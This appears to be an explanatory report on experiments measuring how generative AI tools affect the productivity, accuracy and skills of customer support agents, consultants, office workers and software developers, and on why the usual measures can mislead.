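Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran two randomised trials in 2024 on Taobao, its main shopping site. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on the larger one, which covered 5,940 support agents with less than a year in the job. For four weeks, about half of them had an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. It used Alibaba's Qwen models, which are newer than GPT-3 but much less capable than the models of late 2026.

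Agents with access identified the customer's problem 8% faster, but their chats were only 1% shorter. They used a suggestion in about a fifth of their chats, which helps explain the small effect. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules on what an agent may offer stayed the same, so an agent could explain a refusal faster and more politely but still had to refuse.

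As in the American study, the weakest agents gained most and the best lost a little. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the bottom fifth and fell by 0.28 for the top fifth, whose customers also came back slightly more often. The top fifth were the best of a fairly new group. When they used the assistant, they seem to have spent more time in other customers' chats, and they replied more slowly later in a conversation. The researchers think this disrupted their usual way of working, but they don't regard it as proven.

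The trial also gives a rough idea of how well agents filtered the assistant's advice. The researchers checked whether the assistant's diagnosis matched the category the agent recorded at the end of the chat. The top fifth of agents used 19.7% of the suggestions that matched and 15.5% of those that didn't, while the bottom fifth used 40.4% and 37.0%. Both groups used matching suggestions only slightly more often. This is an imperfect test of how well agents catch errors, since the agent's final category isn't always right and the suggestion may have influenced it.

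In the second trial, an AI agent handled some of the chats while a human supervised. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed 647 workers over 17 days. Alibaba let the AI take only standard problems, and the workers handled everything else as before. On the standard problems, chats became 17% shorter and customers were no more likely to return within a week, but ratings fell by 0.41 points.

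A manager who looked only at the overall average would have missed that drop, because the change in ratings across all chats was too small to distinguish from chance. Standard problems made up less than 6% of chats, and ratings on the rest rose by 0.09 points, apparently because workers could give those customers more attention. If the AI took over half the chats and the effects on each type stayed the same, the overall average would fall noticeably.

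Workers took over 12% of the AI's chats on their own initiative, often because they saw early signs of trouble. These chats led to slightly fewer repeat contacts than similar chats that humans handled throughout, although that result is statistically weak. In another 9%, an algorithm called the worker in after detecting that the customer was frustrated, and repeat contacts rose by 6 percentage points. The two groups of chats may have differed from the start, so early intervention may not explain the whole gap. But sensing that a conversation is about to go wrong is an example of tacit knowledge, and these workers had been handling such conversations themselves until the trial began. The trial lasted only 17 days, too short to show whether they would still sense trouble after two years of supervising.

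Wang and colleagues warn that workers who only supervise may gradually lose their knowledge of customers' problems, and they see this as a reason to have those workers handle some chats from start to finish. They did not measure whether this loss happens. Ni and colleagues leave long-run learning and deskilling to future research. In both trials, Alibaba gave the tool to all its workers the day after the experiment ended, so it no longer had a comparison group for detecting a slow change.

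AI can also help agents without suggesting what to say. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Montizaan, Özgül and colleagues, 2025) studied a financial services company that used an AI tool to give feedback on agents' performance and guide their training. In a staggered rollout, handling time fell by 10% and customer satisfaction rose slightly. Less experienced agents sped up more, partly because they put customers on hold for less time. This kind of tool is meant to improve agents' own skills, so its benefits should be less likely to disappear if it fails.

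Few trials set out to measure learning. One exception is *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, a registered trial of generative AI tools among sales and support staff at a large technology company. Its planned outcomes include "subsequent learning," satisfaction, and turnover.

### Two companies that changed course

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the American company could have handled the same number of issues with 12% fewer working hours. Some companies have acted on similar estimates and then changed their minds.

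Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and resolved them in under two minutes on average, according to Customer Experience Dive. It also said the assistant did the work of 700 employees. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna stopped hiring for more than a year while it developed its AI.

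In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The company began testing a new group of human agents who log in remotely when they want to work.

Klarna described this change as more limited than the reversal many headlines reported. Siemiatkowski denied that the company was turning away from AI, according to Mousicos (2025) in *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*. The assistant was still handling two-thirds of inquiries, and the new agents were meant to replace the few thousand that Klarna already employed through outside firms. Klarna was therefore mostly changing which humans handled the remaining third.

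Siemiatkowski also didn't say which measure of quality had fallen. Klarna reported an improvement in one measure, a 25% drop in repeat issues after the assistant launched. Both could be true if, for example, the assistant handled simple questions well but customers with difficult ones struggled to reach a competent person. Siemiatkowski blamed the emphasis on cost and didn't mention lost expertise, so the case is evidence that Klarna judged its support too narrowly, but not that its staff had become less skilled.

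In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to answer the phone. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. The staff's union, the Finance Sector Union, disputed this and took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones.

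The bank withdrew the cuts in August and apologised. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, it said that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The bank thus admitted misjudging how many people it needed, but the statement doesn't confirm the union's account of call volumes.

The two claims about calls may both be true. If calls would have grown by 3,000 a week without the bot and the bot handled 2,000 of them, staff would still have had 1,000 more to answer. The bank could have reported the bot's effect accurately and still been wrong to cut the jobs.

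The bank found its mistake within weeks because a staff shortage quickly causes longer queues and more overtime. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports that the bank also offered the affected employees the chance to stay in their current roles. It could therefore undo the decision without training replacements. The mistake would have been much harder to correct if the bank had discovered it two years after its experienced staff had left.

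## What did the consulting and office work experiments measure?

A company's software can usually record whether a support agent solved a customer's problem. But consultants give advice, and office work is a mixture of emails, meetings and documents, so researchers who study these jobs have to decide what counts as good work before they can measure whether AI improves it.

### A product launch that GPT-4 handled well

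The best-known experiment took place at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 of its consultants in May and June 2023. Everyone first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model at the time), or with GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts. The consultants had good reason to try, because BCG told supervisors who the top 20% were, and the bottom 5% lost a credit that counted towards their annual bonus.

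About half the consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. They completed up to 18 tasks, such as proposing product ideas, analyzing the market and writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful responses on similar tasks.

| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
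| Minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Average grade out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

Three business students graded each answer without knowing who had used AI. The grades rose by 30% with GPT-4 alone and by 34% with the guide, but those percentages depend a lot on the grader. When GPT-4 graded the same answers, the gain in points was similar but came to only 17% to 19%, because GPT-4 gave the group without AI a much higher average than the students did, 7.1. Design students who knew footwear graded the answers to all the questions and found gains of 36% to 39%. When such students judged only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, the gains were 12% to 14%.

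Ranking people by grade avoids the problem of where the grading scale starts. The published statistics imply that if one consultant with GPT-4 and one without it were chosen at random, the one with GPT-4 would have the higher average grade about 93% of the time. As in customer support, the weaker half gained more, but in this experiment the stronger half clearly gained too.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a similarly strong result from an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In the experiment, 791 professionals worked on real product problems, alone or with a colleague, and individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it. Grading a proposal doesn't measure what colleagues may learn from each other by writing it together, so a company might overlook that benefit if it concludes that one person can now do the work of two.

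### A case that GPT-4 got wrong

The other 373 BCG consultants advised the chief executive of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of figures. The right answer depended on details in the interviews, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. BCG and the researchers designed the case so that someone who simply pasted all the material into GPT-4 would get the wrong brand.

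Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand. The share fell to 70.6% with GPT-4 and to 60% with GPT-4 and the guide, an average drop of 19 percentage points. The guide may have encouraged people to trust the model too much, although the difference between the two AI groups was only borderline significant.

The other measures improved with AI. Consultants with GPT-4 finished 18% faster, and those who also had the guide finished 30% faster. Graders scored how clear, coherent and persuasive the advice was, and the average was 5.9 out of 10 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4 alone, and 7.3 with GPT-4 and the guide. Even among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with AI wrote more convincing recommendations.

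Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the limit of what AI does well a "jagged technological frontier" because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. They blame the 19-point drop in correct answers on consultants relying too heavily on the model, a problem Dell'Acqua had earlier studied in recruiters. But they measured the drop on a single case, chosen because GPT-4 would fail at it, so a firm can't use that figure to estimate how often AI would mislead its consultants in ordinary work.

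The GPT-4 results also describe a model from April 2023. A current model would probably get this case right, and consultants who trusted it would then do better than those who didn't. People can now hand over a wider range of work too. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that users give agents requests that combine several interdependent tasks, including kinds of work that the same people almost never brought to a search tool. The GPT-4 results are therefore out of date as a guide to which tasks AI can do, but wrong advice is still hard to notice wherever a model makes mistakes.

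### Grading advice without knowing the answer

The researchers could detect the drop in correctness only because they knew the right answer. A firm that looked at just speed and the graders' clarity scores would have judged the AI a success on both tasks.

A consultancy usually has no correct answer to check its real advice against. Suppose a client follows a recommendation to invest in brand A, and A's sales rise by 4% over two years. Nobody will know whether brand B would have grown by 10% with the same money. If a competitor raised its prices in the meantime, even the 4% would be hard to attribute to the advice. The consultancy can ask whether the client was satisfied, but a client is likely to be more satisfied with a persuasive report, and AI had made even the wrong reports more persuasive.

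The experiment shows that a high score for clarity is poor evidence that the advice is right. It does not show that BCG's managers would have missed the errors, because the graders did not know the right answer and the researchers did not ask them to look for it. Some of the graders were BCG consultants, who might well have found the mistake if they had been checking the advice against the interview notes.

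One solution is to give people work with a known target. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) asked 50 designers and 50 product managers to make three changes to a social media app, such as switching it to dark colours. Half of each group could use Figma Make, which produces designs from typed requests. A moderator stopped timing only when the design matched a reference picture, so nobody could save time by handing in worse work.

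Among people who finished, those with the tool took about 20% less time. Most of the gain came from the product managers, and the designers as a group showed no clear overall saving. The researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool. Leaving out people who didn't finish can also distort a comparison of speed if the slowest members of one group are more likely to give up. The reference picture removed much of the judgement from the task, because somebody else had already decided what the screen should look like. The trial measures how fast people carry out a design decision, which is only part of a designer's job.

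Another solution is to measure how the work performs in the market. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, had more than 2,200 people create advertisements, each paired with either another person or an AI agent. People rated the advertisements, and the researchers then checked those ratings by showing the advertisements to the public about 5 million times. This works for advertising because an advertiser can count clicks within days, but a client can't test corporate strategies on that scale.

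### Two hours less email

Microsoft's researchers avoided the grading problem by measuring what people did instead of how well they did it. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months. Half of them, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and writing software. It can summarise an email chain, draft a reply or list the decisions made in a meeting. The researchers took their figures from the software's logs instead of workers' own estimates, but they could not see the content of anybody's work.

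The November 2025 version of the paper reports that workers who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email in the second half of the experiment. The May 2025 version gives averages for the whole period. Workers who were offered Copilot, including those who never opened it, spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, from a starting point of 11.7. Workers who used it in at least half the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours.

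The 1.3-hour figure comes from directly comparing the two randomly assigned groups. The researchers got 3.6 hours by attributing the whole saving to regular users, so that figure is too high if occasional users also saved time. A company that plans to buy a licence for every employee should start from the smallest number, because it will also pay for people who rarely use the tool. The average worker with access used Copilot in only 41% of weeks, and firm averages ranged from 6% to 75%.

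Much else stayed the same. Workers replied to about as many email conversations as before. They spent as long in meetings, even though they used Copilot most there. Regular Word users didn't finish noticeably more documents as the main author. Dillon and colleagues found no change in the number or mix of tasks people did.

Most employees write email to support their real work, and few companies want more of it. People could therefore save two hours a week and produce no more, unless they use the time for other work. Of the 3.6 hours that regular users saved, about 50 minutes came from outside normal working hours. Saving that time benefits the worker and is perhaps a reason to stay in the job, but it adds nothing to output.

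Coordination is another obstacle. A worker can change how they handle their inbox alone, but shortening a weekly meeting requires everyone else to agree. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Dillon and colleagues think this is the main reason meetings didn't change, and they expect larger effects once firms reorganise work around the tool. Workers with more Copilot users around them did not clearly change more, but even in those teams most colleagues lacked access.

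Some of the benefit may also not show up in the logs. Regular users gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least half an hour without email. If an analyst used that time to write a better report, the software would still count one report. Losses could go unrecorded too. Someone who reads only the summary of a long email chain might remember less about how colleagues reached a decision, but still send the same number of replies.

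### A government department checks its time savings

Britain's Department for Business and Trade tried the same assistant from October to December 2024. It gave out 1,000 licences, about 70% of them to volunteers. Its analysts then asked staff to keep a diary for a week, and 300 people returned usable diaries. In the department's report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 72% of them said they were satisfied with the tool.

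The diaries relied on guesses, as most claims about hours saved do, but the analysts also asked whether people had used what Copilot produced and whether they would have done the task without it. If the answer to either question was no, they counted the time spent as a loss. Suppose someone spends 30 minutes making an image with Copilot, guesses that it would have taken two hours by hand, and then throws it away. Simple subtraction gives a saving of an hour and a half, but the department would count a loss of half an hour.

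| Task | Average hours saved, as reported | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The adjustment removed more than two-thirds of the apparent saving on data analysis but barely changed the figure for drafting. It may remove too much in some cases, because an employee who uses Copilot to analyse figures that nobody had time for before has done extra work that could be worth having.

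The analysts also watched 11 people do short tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and a colleague scored the results without knowing which were which. People with Copilot made a presentation in 11 minutes, compared with 18 for people without it, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with a perfect 5. They summarised reports more accurately and in 13 minutes rather than 42. On data analysis they were slower and less accurate, although the diaries had recorded a time saving. With two or three people in each group, one weak performer could account for any of these differences. The method is still good because it measures speed and accuracy on the same piece of work.

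The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had improved productivity, but it had collected little data on that question, so this is weak evidence against a gain. The department was part of a wider trial, the UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, which covered 20,000 employees. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to Werner (2025), in *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains*. Staff could have saved time without becoming more productive, since some at the department said they had used their spare time for training or a walk at lunch.

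When the pilot ended, some users, especially those with disabilities, found it hard to adjust to working without Copilot. They might have lost some skill in three months, or they might have missed a useful tool with their skills unchanged. The department could have checked for lost skill by having former users repeat the observed tasks, but its evaluation had no measurements of their work from before the pilot for comparison.

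### Managers with AI agents

In a newer experiment, reported in *Beyond Black Boxes*, researchers recruited 976 managers online and taught them all the same method for developing a business strategy. Some managers then worked on a strategic problem alone, some used the general chatbot GPT-4o, and others used a team of three specialised AI agents designed around the method. Experts rated the resulting strategies, and the managers said how confident they were in them.

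Managers in both AI groups became more confident than those who worked alone. The experts' ratings of their strategies rose modestly with GPT-4o but, on average, did not rise with the agents. Experienced managers produced better strategies with the agents without becoming overconfident. Managers with advanced degrees became more confident but did not produce better strategies. These two subgroup results need repeating, because comparing enough subgroups will produce some differences by chance.

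The experiment is also a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. The researchers deliberately tested a simplified system, which used three of its original ten agents and advised managers instead of carrying out work on its own. The experiment is most useful because it measured confidence and quality separately. A company that only surveyed its managers would have seen success in both AI groups and had no reason to suspect that the more elaborate system was adding less.

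Harvard Business School researchers registered a trial, *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, to test agents built with local knowledge against a centrally built agent and standard Copilot at a large company. They planned to measure quality and productivity over ten days in February 2026.

### Was anyone tested without the tool?

| Study | What it measured | Time with AI | Tested without AI afterwards? |
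|---|---|---|---|
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Speed, completion, grades, correct answers | Part of a five-hour session | No, only beforehand |
| Dillon and colleagues | Time on email, meetings and documents | Six months | No |
| Department for Business and Trade | Diaries, satisfaction, 11 observed sessions | Three months | No |
| Stewart and colleagues | Time to match a target design | Three design tasks | No |
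| *Beyond Black Boxes* | Expert ratings, confidence | One strategy exercise | No |

All five experiments included some comparison with people who lacked the tool, but none retested users after taking it away. At BCG such a test would have revealed little about deskilling, because experienced consultants don't lose a skill in a few hours. The Copilot experiment lasted long enough that skills could have changed somewhat, but its logs recorded how long people worked, not what they could do.

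*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) included a test without AI. 1,174 adults solved a workplace-style business problem with or without an AI assistant, then all did a follow-up exercise unaided. AI narrowed the productivity gap between more and less educated people while they were using it, but their underlying differences still affected how well they worked on their own. Those given the assistant had used it for only one task, so the follow-up could show whether they had learnt something from it, but not how years of relying on it would affect them.

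## What did the software development studies measure?

Software teams keep their code in version control systems, which record the author and date of every change. Researchers can therefore count developers' output over several years without asking them to log their work. AI tools have made these counts harder to interpret by changing how much code developers write, how they divide it up and how closely their colleagues read it.

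### From a bug report to a release

Suppose the payroll company's program miscalculates holiday pay for part-time staff. A developer writes a fix and submits it as a *pull request*, a proposal to change the shared program. A colleague reviews the code, asks for one correction and approves it. The developer then merges the change into the program, and the company releases a new version to customers. If the release causes a fault, the team removes (*reverts*) the change or writes another fix. Managers can measure this work at several points, and AI can distort each measure.

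| Measure | What the team counts | How AI can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Code volume | Lines added or changed | AI may write longer code that does the same job |
| Completed changes | Merged pull requests | Developers may split the same work into more pieces |
| Cycle time | Time from the first saved edit to the merge | Writing takes less time, but the change may wait longer for a reviewer |
| Defects | Bug reports, or the share of changes that the team reverts | Extra trivial changes lower the share, while AI testing turns up old bugs and raises the count |
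| Failed releases | Share of releases that cause a fault, and the time needed to repair it | An AI agent may repair a fault that nobody on the team understands |
| Survey answers | Developers' own estimates of time saved | Work that takes less effort can feel faster than it is |

Code volume is the easiest measure to misread. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a group that tests AI systems, asked what this implies about a typical Anthropic researcher's output. All the economic models in Kwa's analysis imply that coding agents have more than doubled that output if each new line is as good and as concise as lines written before 2025. Much depends on that assumption. If the average new line does half as much as an old one, the eightfold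 rise is equivalent to a fourfold one. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's analysis.

### Three trials of an early coding assistant

In 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer ran randomised trials of GitHub Copilot. At the time, Copilot was an autocomplete tool that suggested code as a developer typed. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined the results for 4,867 developers and estimated that using Copilot raised the number of pull requests a developer completed each week by 26%.

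The last column of the table gives the 95% range implied by the published standard errors.

| Company | Developers in the trial | Dates | Change in completed pull requests | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | 320 | July to December 2023 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
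| Combined | | | +26% | +6% to +46% |

The ranges are wide because developers complete no pull requests in most weeks. Before the trial, developers at Microsoft averaged 0.86 a week, so a 27% rise is about one more pull request a month. A second Accenture trial was abandoned after layoffs affected 42% of its participants, and including its remaining data lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

These figures are for developers who used Copilot. Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers with access signed up in the first two weeks, so the gain per licence was much smaller than the gain per user.

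The evidence on quality was mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a somewhat larger share of the code, but at Accenture, the success rate of builds (attempts to turn written code into a working program) fell by 17%. Cui and colleagues could not inspect the code itself. Two of the six authors worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

The trials are good evidence that autocomplete helped developers finish more changes in 2023, and less experienced developers apparently gained the most. They are a poor guide to agents that write whole features. None of the reported outcomes measures what the developers could do without Copilot.

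### Developers who felt faster but were slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, timed developers' work instead of counting their output. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each on average, and forecast how long each one would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. Because the developers had described each task beforehand, they could not improve the result by writing longer code or splitting the work into pieces.

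Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a 39% cut and machine learning specialists 38%.

Screen recordings suggest why tasks took longer with AI. Developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also said the AI did not use important tacit knowledge about their projects, which is plausible because the programs averaged more than a million lines of code. Yet with AI they produced 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take, so a company that counted lines would have recorded a large gain even though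 the work was slower.

The slowdown result is now out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models. They also knew their projects unusually well, and with only 16 of them, the true increase in completion time could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The mismatch between how fast the developers thought they were and how long they took matters more for companies today, since many still calculate returns from the hours that staff say they save.

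### A follow-up that METR did not trust

METR (2026) started a second study in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. With AI, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (range 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took an estimated 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect.

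METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to refuse.

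Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to 2 hours each and makes no difference to the other five, so the total falls from 100 hours to 60, a saving of 40%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the six left in the trial take 60 hours without AI and 52 with it, a saving of 13%.

A reanalysis of METR's data fits this account. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which are the tasks they had most reason to withhold.

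Time records had also become unreliable, because developers often started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited. A developer who ran two tasks side by side for three hours might log three hours for each, or six in total. Some developers also didn't finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

Partly on the basis of interviews, METR still thinks AI was probably speeding these developers up by early 2026, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the acceleration as material. That is very likely right given how much the tools had improved, but the study can't show how large the effect was.

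Like self-reported savings, the estimate for the ten returning developers would improve if they had become slower at working without AI. Better tools are the more likely explanation for most of the change. To rule out a loss of skill, METR would have needed to give the developers comparable tasks without AI in both studies.

### The disappearing comparison group

METR's problem is a general one. Microsoft ended its Copilot trial early, in April 2023, because developers in the comparison group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted access. Alibaba gave its support assistant to everyone the day after its trials ended. The more useful people find a tool, the harder it is to withhold it from a comparison group, and the people who still go without it become less typical of everyone else.

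Researchers can instead compare a newer tool with an older one. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, in effect did this at Microsoft, where engineers had been able to use other versions of Copilot for years. This comparison may be more useful to a company choosing what to buy, since the company doesn't intend to go back to working without AI.

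METR's follow-up doesn't show whether developers retained their skills. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. That could reflect lost skill or only a preference, as could the difficulty British civil servants had when their Copilot pilot ended.

METR is considering several changes to its study design, including shorter trials with higher pay, set tasks, and assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. The last would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but would probably make them even less willing to take part. Unlike METR, a company can make doing some tasks without AI part of the job. It would have to start early, because a developer who joins after the rollout has no earlier record to compare with.

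### More changes, less human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents at a mid-sized software firm, tracking 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The firm supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

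He and colleagues found that the average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. They attribute a rise of roughly 50% to each developer's own use of AI, though other methods give estimates as low as 14%. The rest of the increase happened across all developers at once, so they could not separate the effect of better AI models from other causes. The gain was clear in newer parts of the codebase, at 44%, but small and statistically uncertain in parts begun before 2022.

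A public target encourages people to inflate the count, as Amazon's leaderboard did, but the evidence here suggests that developers did not inflate the number of pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting up work would have shrunk it, and developers added new features and bug fixes faster than routine maintenance. None of the checks addressed whether the additional features were worth having.

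Reviewers could not keep up because the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The company filled the gap with automated AI review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

The shares understate the change because the total tripled, with about 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 before the target. Human reviewers commented on about 39 of those 100 and 65 of the 310, so they were doing more careful reviewing than before. But the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The company's official measure, merged pull requests, did not capture these changes in review.

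Review is also how developers learn about parts of a program they didn't write. When a colleague reads a change and asks why it works that way, two people understand it afterwards. If an AI tool approves the change instead, the code may be just as sound, but no second person has learnt about it.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues found a smaller gain across a much larger workforce. Microsoft engineers who adopted command-line agents, which can edit files and run programs on their own, merged about 24% more pull requests than the researchers estimated they would have otherwise. The gain lasted throughout the four-month study. Compared with their own weeks without the tools, engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used them on three days and 50% more in weeks when they used them on at least five. Some of this difference may arise because engineers use the tools more in busy weeks.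 The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two tools studied, and they acknowledge that they may have missed harm to quality.

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, 2025) provides older evidence on the burden of review, from open-source projects after Copilot arrived. Less experienced contributors produced more, while the core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. An average over a whole project could show only a gain and hide the effect on core developers.

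### Defects and later maintenance

At the company that doubled its output, the share of changes that developers reverted stayed flat. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the week or two after merging AI-written code. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also note that reverts miss many defects, and that a large increase in new changes dilutes the share. A two-week window would also miss faults that appear later, such as one that appears only when the tax year ends.

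Broader data are more concerning but provide weaker evidence. DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in 2025. According to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), those who reported more AI use also reported faster delivery but less stable releases. The survey can't show that AI caused the instability, because teams in a hurry may both adopt AI and release less stable software.

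The large-scale figures on faults in live software during 2026 come from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams and has data on 22,000 developers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, reports that by May these developers' individual output was still up, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. Faros benefits if companies believe they need closer measurement, so independent researchers should repeat the analysis before anyone relies on the size of these increases.

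Effects on maintenance take longer to appear. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) follows 37,623 pull requests by five commercial agents and comparable human developers for 90 days after merging, and recommends a longer period for future work. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) proposes a more direct test, built from 100 sequences of maintenance tasks in real Python projects. Agents attempt the same later task twice, once on code previously changed by agents and once on code previously changed by human developers. A company could run the same test on its own code, but it would learn only how hard the code is for agents to maintain, not for people. In *Echoes of AI*, a controlled experiment cited by He and colleagues, human developers who later extended code that others had written with AI found it no harder to maintain.

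### Does the team still understand its own code?

Code can pass every test even if nobody on the team can explain it. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, calls a team's loss of shared understanding *cognitive debt*. A team's members together need to understand enough to change the program safely, though no single developer has to understand all of it. Storey argues that AI lets cognitive debt grow faster and makes it harder to detect.

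Practising developers have suggested ways to detect it. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners. Several propose tracking how often releases fail and how long repairs take. One describes a ten-minute fix turning into a four-hour investigation once nobody understands the system. Another practitioner concedes that "none of these metrics measure human understanding directly". These are experienced people's opinions and anecdotes, so they don't show how common the problem is.

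Repair time is a doubtful measure of how well a team understands its code, because agents now do much of the repairing. One developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". The agent then fixes the bug and the team reruns its tests. If that works, repairs could get quicker while the team's understanding declines.

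Some older measures use authorship to estimate how well developers know the code. The best known is the *truck factor*, the smallest number of people whose sudden departure would leave a project in serious trouble. Researchers calculate it from version control records, assuming that people know the code they wrote. *The Substrate Collapse* (2026) argues that AI breaks this assumption. A developer who skims 5,000 lines from an AI agent and merges them gets credit for knowing all 5,000. If several colleagues do the same across the program, the truck factor rises and the company appears safer.

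*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) did test understanding directly. It used *seeded errors*, known mistakes placed in the work to see whether people find them. The 35 participants, a mixture of students, academics and professional developers, wrote one short piece of code themselves and another with an AI chatbot, without knowing that a test of understanding would follow. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces, and in a third that the participants had never seen, and asked them to find the errors without AI.

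| Code | Errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

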